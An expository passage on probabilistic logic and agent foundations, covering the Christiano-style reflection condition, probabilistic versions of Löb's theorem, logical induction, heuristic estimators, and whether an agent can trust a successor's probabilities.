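1. Consider all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T's theorems. For each assignment X, let f(X) be the set of those that are certain of every true statement "a < prob(A) < b" about X.
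2. f(X) is never empty. We can take a model of T, interpret "prob" in it as X, and give that model all the weight.
3. A mixture of two assignments in f(X) is also in f(X).
4. Suppose a sequence of assignments X₁, X₂, … approaches X, and we choose a member of each f(Xᵢ) so that these members approach Y. Then Y is in f(X). This is because if X puts A strictly between a and b, so do all the Xᵢ that are close enough to X. The step would fail for exact values.
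5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some X is in f(X). This assignment satisfies the condition about itself.

An early draft stated the theorem only for sentences that do not contain "prob", which would make it trivial, although the proof already covered the whole language. A reader pointed out the problem in the discussion under Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

### Full reflection, at a price

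If we replace "provable" with "has probability 1", the reflection principle for A becomes "if prob(A) = 1, then A". An assignment that satisfies the condition gives this sentence probability 1 for every A. If Pr(A) = 1, then A is certain, so the whole sentence is too. If Pr(A) < 1, the assignment gives probability 1 to "prob(A) < 1", so the sentence's "if" clause is certainly false and the sentence is certainly true.

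So the reasoner is certain of every instance of the schema, including the one for 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem fails for "has probability 1". Montague's argument rules out this much trust for any provability predicate, but it depends on D1. Here D1 fails for R, because the reasoner is certain of R and also certain that it is not certain of R.

This trust is less useful than it looks because, as with Rosser's predicate, it comes from knowing the answer in advance. The reasoner trusts itself about A because it already knows roughly what probability A has.

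R also forces the reasoner to believe in nonstandard numbers. The reasoner is certain that prob(R) is below 1, but for each ordinary number n it is also certain that prob(R) is above 1 − 1/n. Both can hold only if the gap between prob(R) and 1 is smaller than every positive ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses R to prove that every such assignment gives a total weight of zero to models with only ordinary numbers. The proof relies on adding up infinitely many weights, and the post shows that we can keep the ordinary numbers if we require weights to add up only for finitely many cases at a time.

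### What the result leaves out

No program can calculate, even approximately, a coherent assignment that gives PA's theorems probability 1. If one could, we could go through all sentences in order, accepting either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first showed to have positive probability together with our earlier choices. This would give a consistent, mechanically checkable theory that contains PA and settles every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a stronger limit for the assignments that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir studied, which give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can even define one of these assignments, because such a formula would also define arithmetical truth.

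The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the condition in general. Suppose it were certain of this and of its own coherence:

1. It could argue that if prob(R) < 1, then "prob(R) < 1" has probability 1.
2. That sentence is equivalent to R, so prob(R) would be 1. This contradicts the supposition.
3. So it would be certain that prob(R) is not below 1, and therefore that R is false. But we have seen that Pr(R) = 1.

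According to the *Walkthrough*, nobody knew whether a weaker condition could hold for the probability assignment, be assigned probability 1 by it, and still capture what makes reflection useful.

More importantly for building a successor, an agent can know its own probabilities without trusting them. The condition relates a probability assignment only to itself. A successor that has had longer to think will have different probabilities, and the condition gives the agent no reason to expect them to be accurate. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle remains unresolved until someone finds a computable version and shows how a self-modifying agent would use it.

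### Probabilistic versions of Löb's theorem

Whether some form of Löb's theorem holds for probabilities depends on which derivability conditions survive. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a small set of axioms under which "has probability 1" satisfies D1 and D2, and A and not-A never both have probability 1. Adding D3 makes these axioms inconsistent:

1. R implies that R does not have probability 1. So by D1 and D2, if "R has probability 1" itself has probability 1, then not-R has probability 1.
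2. By D3, if R has probability 1, then so does "R has probability 1", and so does not-R.
3. R and not-R cannot both have probability 1. So R does not have probability 1, which is R.
4. We have proved R, so by D1 it has probability 1. This contradicts step 3.

This is essentially Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the axioms already state that certainty is consistent. D3 could still be true in every case. The contradiction comes from making it an axiom, which lets us apply D1 to its consequences.

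D2 also fails if "provable" is replaced with "has probability above 0.9". A → B and A may both have probability 0.95 while B has only 0.9, because the two chances of error add up. A commenter on the post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* asked whether a margin of error in one of these principles had any justification other than stopping the derivation of Löb's theorem. Another, who claimed no expertise, could not see one. Sentences like R seem to give at least a reason for margins in general, because they make exact self-knowledge impossible whether or not we care about Löb's theorem.

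*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem for sentences such as K, which is equivalent to "prob(K) > 1/2". K is the counterpart of Henkin's sentence, which Löb's theorem showed to be provable. But the reflection condition does not determine K's probability, because the reasoning we used for Q excludes every value except 0, 1/2 and 1, and none of these leads to a contradiction.

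Payor's lemma carries over more easily because its proof never combines two uncertain sentences. The proof needs only D1 and the rule that if T proves A → B, then T proves that B has a high probability whenever A does. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* discusses axioms of this kind and whether they are consistent, since they state facts about the probabilities in the same language whose sentences have those probabilities. The axioms imply something like the 2013 reflection condition, which is known to be consistent, and the paper cites this as some reassurance.

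### Logical induction

No program can calculate a coherent assignment, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one that approaches coherence. Each day it revises its probabilities while a slower process lists theorems of T. For example, when n is large, it should give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7", and move to 0% or 100% after someone has calculated the digit.

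The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in A pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and Prₙ(A) is its price on day n. A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell each day, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its trades must change continuously with the prices. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. Suppose shares in the claim that a given digit of π is 7 always cost 20 cents. A trader could sell one, wait until the digit was known, and then sell a share for another digit. Provided that 7 appears about one time in ten, the trader would gain about 10 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit.

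The program finds suitable prices as follows:

1. It lists all the traders, and scales down each one's trades so that the trader can never lose more than a fixed budget.
2. It combines them into one large trader, giving those further down the list less and less weight.
3. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

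Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Roughly, we raise the price of anything the trader would buy and lower the price of anything it would sell, until it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. The trader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the large one could too.

Continuity avoids a contradiction here, as open intervals did in the reflection condition. Let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 80 cents". If traders could react to the exact price, they would all buy at 79.99 cents and all sell at 80. Because their trades change gradually with the price, buying and selling balance at a price very close to 80 cents. As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents.

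#### Trusting later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, for a sentence A and a probability p:

> Given that it will later assign A a probability above p, it now assigns A a probability of at least about p.

The exact theorem concerns a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, …, which a program must be able to write down quickly. Let f(n) be a day later than n. Let w be 0 if the probability of Aₙ on day f(n) is at most p, and 1 if it is above p by at least a small margin, with w rising steadily in between. If Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and Aₙ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, then

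> Eₙ(Aₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w) − eₙ, where the error eₙ shrinks to 0.

Dividing by Eₙ(w) gives the rough version. The gradual rise of w matters because of sentences like "on day f(n), my probability will be below 1/2". If the later probability is exactly 1/2, this sentence is false, and today's reasoner can work that out. With a sharp cutoff at 1/2, the theorem would require the reasoner to give a false sentence a probability of at least 1/2. The gradual weight is zero when the later probability is exactly 1/2, so this requirement does not arise.

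A related theorem states that the current probability of Aₙ is approximately the expected value of its later probability. So a logical inductor does not keep assigning a low probability to a sentence whose expected later probability is high.

#### Belief in consistency

A logical inductor based on PA also learns to trust PA, in a limited sense. Let f(n) now be any number that a program can calculate from n, however fast f(n) grows. As n grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. The same inductor also learns to trust, in this sense, any other consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms, including much stronger ones such as ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice.

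A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would also pass this test. But if a program can quickly write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if that theory's shortest contradiction would take far longer to find.

By contrast, the probability of the single sentence "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it and no amount of calculation rules out nonstandard proofs. As with proofs of limited length, trust in every finite case does not imply trust in the general sentence. But PA needed a long proof for each limit, whereas a logical inductor reaches its belief about the limit f(n) by day n, even if f(n) is far too large for it to check any such proof.

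#### What "in the limit" leaves out

These theorems describe what happens eventually, but they do not give a useful date by which the errors become small. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". We could replace its probabilities on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

An agent that must decide today whether to build a successor therefore gets no guarantee about that decision. The theorems are about long sequences of similar questions, and the agent's question may come too early in its sequence. The self-trust theorem is also weak for unlikely events. If the expected value of w shrinks to 0, both sides of the inequality also shrink to 0, so it holds whatever probability the reasoner assigns to A in those rare cases.

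### Weighing heuristic arguments

Another approach keeps the step-by-step character of proof but allows later arguments to overturn its conclusions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians estimate what they cannot prove. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, and so infinitely many in total, though nobody has proved this.

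The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. This is wrong, because one of the two numbers is always even. The estimate changes as soon as someone points this out. For primes that differ by 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, but without a proof we can't exclude a further correction that changes it completely.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, it should respect proofs, irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and it should treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

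Simple candidates fail, including the midpoint of the proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and we can prove nothing else about them. The midpoint for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. The products themselves always add up to 1, because one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also do not expect every valid argument to improve the estimate, since an argument may reveal one correlation but leave out another that would cancel it.

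Löb's theorem does not apply directly to such an estimator, because its thirteen-line proof relies on conclusions that never change. Once T has proved L, line 12 adds that L is provable, and nothing T proves later can withdraw either sentence. An estimator might give L a high value on one set of arguments and a low value after considering one more, so whether L has a high estimate depends on which arguments the estimator has considered. This removes one route to Löb's conclusion but does not show that an estimator could trust itself or a successor. The estimator would also accept ordinary proofs, and Löb's theorem still limits what it can prove about those.

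### Probabilistic agents and their successors

Suppose exactly one of two buttons works, and an agent gives each a 50% chance. It can press one now or leave the choice to a successor that will think longer. It expects the successor to become 90% sure of one button, but does not know which. If it trusts the successor's probabilities, it should expect a 90% chance of success from handing over the choice, compared with 50% from pressing a button itself.

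The agent has not predicted the successor's choice or proved anything about its theory, and the successor can reason the same way about its own successor. The argument works for any agent that maximizes expected value, as long as its successor has the same goal and the agent's estimate of each action's value equals the average it expects for the successor's estimate. The agent's expected value for the successor's best action is then at least as high as its own estimate for any single action. This is much of the appeal of probability here, since the agent in the register example could not approve a successor with the same theory at all.

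The remaining difficulty is justifying the agent's trust in its successor. A logical inductor eventually trusts its own later probabilities, but trust in a successor with a different algorithm needs a separate argument. If the agent's trust can be slightly wrong at each handoff, the errors can also add up over a long chain of successors.

LessWrong lists two attempts at such results by the contributor Diffractor, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* and *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, and a lecture series on tiling that Demski announced in early 2025. The theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched that year also belong to this line of work.

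An agent can also go wrong about its own choice. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described the following case. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "prob(M) < 0.1", so that Pr(M) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if M is false and nothing if M is true, while action B always pays 5. Since M has a 90% chance of being false, A should be worth 9. But there seems to be an assignment that satisfies the reflection condition and leads the agent to choose B:

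1. The agent is certain that it will choose B, so Pr(it chooses A) = 0.
2. To evaluate A, it asks how likely M is given that it chooses A. It works this out from the probabilities that its language describes, where choosing A can have a tiny positive probability.
3. The reflection condition does not constrain what happens inside such an unlikely case. The agent may find that M would then be more than 50% likely.
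4. A therefore seems to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B. This confirms that it never chooses A.

Another participant had run into similar problems and suggested that the agent work out each action's payoff directly from the problem description, without supposing that it chooses that action. The participant expected such agents to reach a Nash equilibrium when they play against each other, where no agent could gain by changing only its own action. The only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate.
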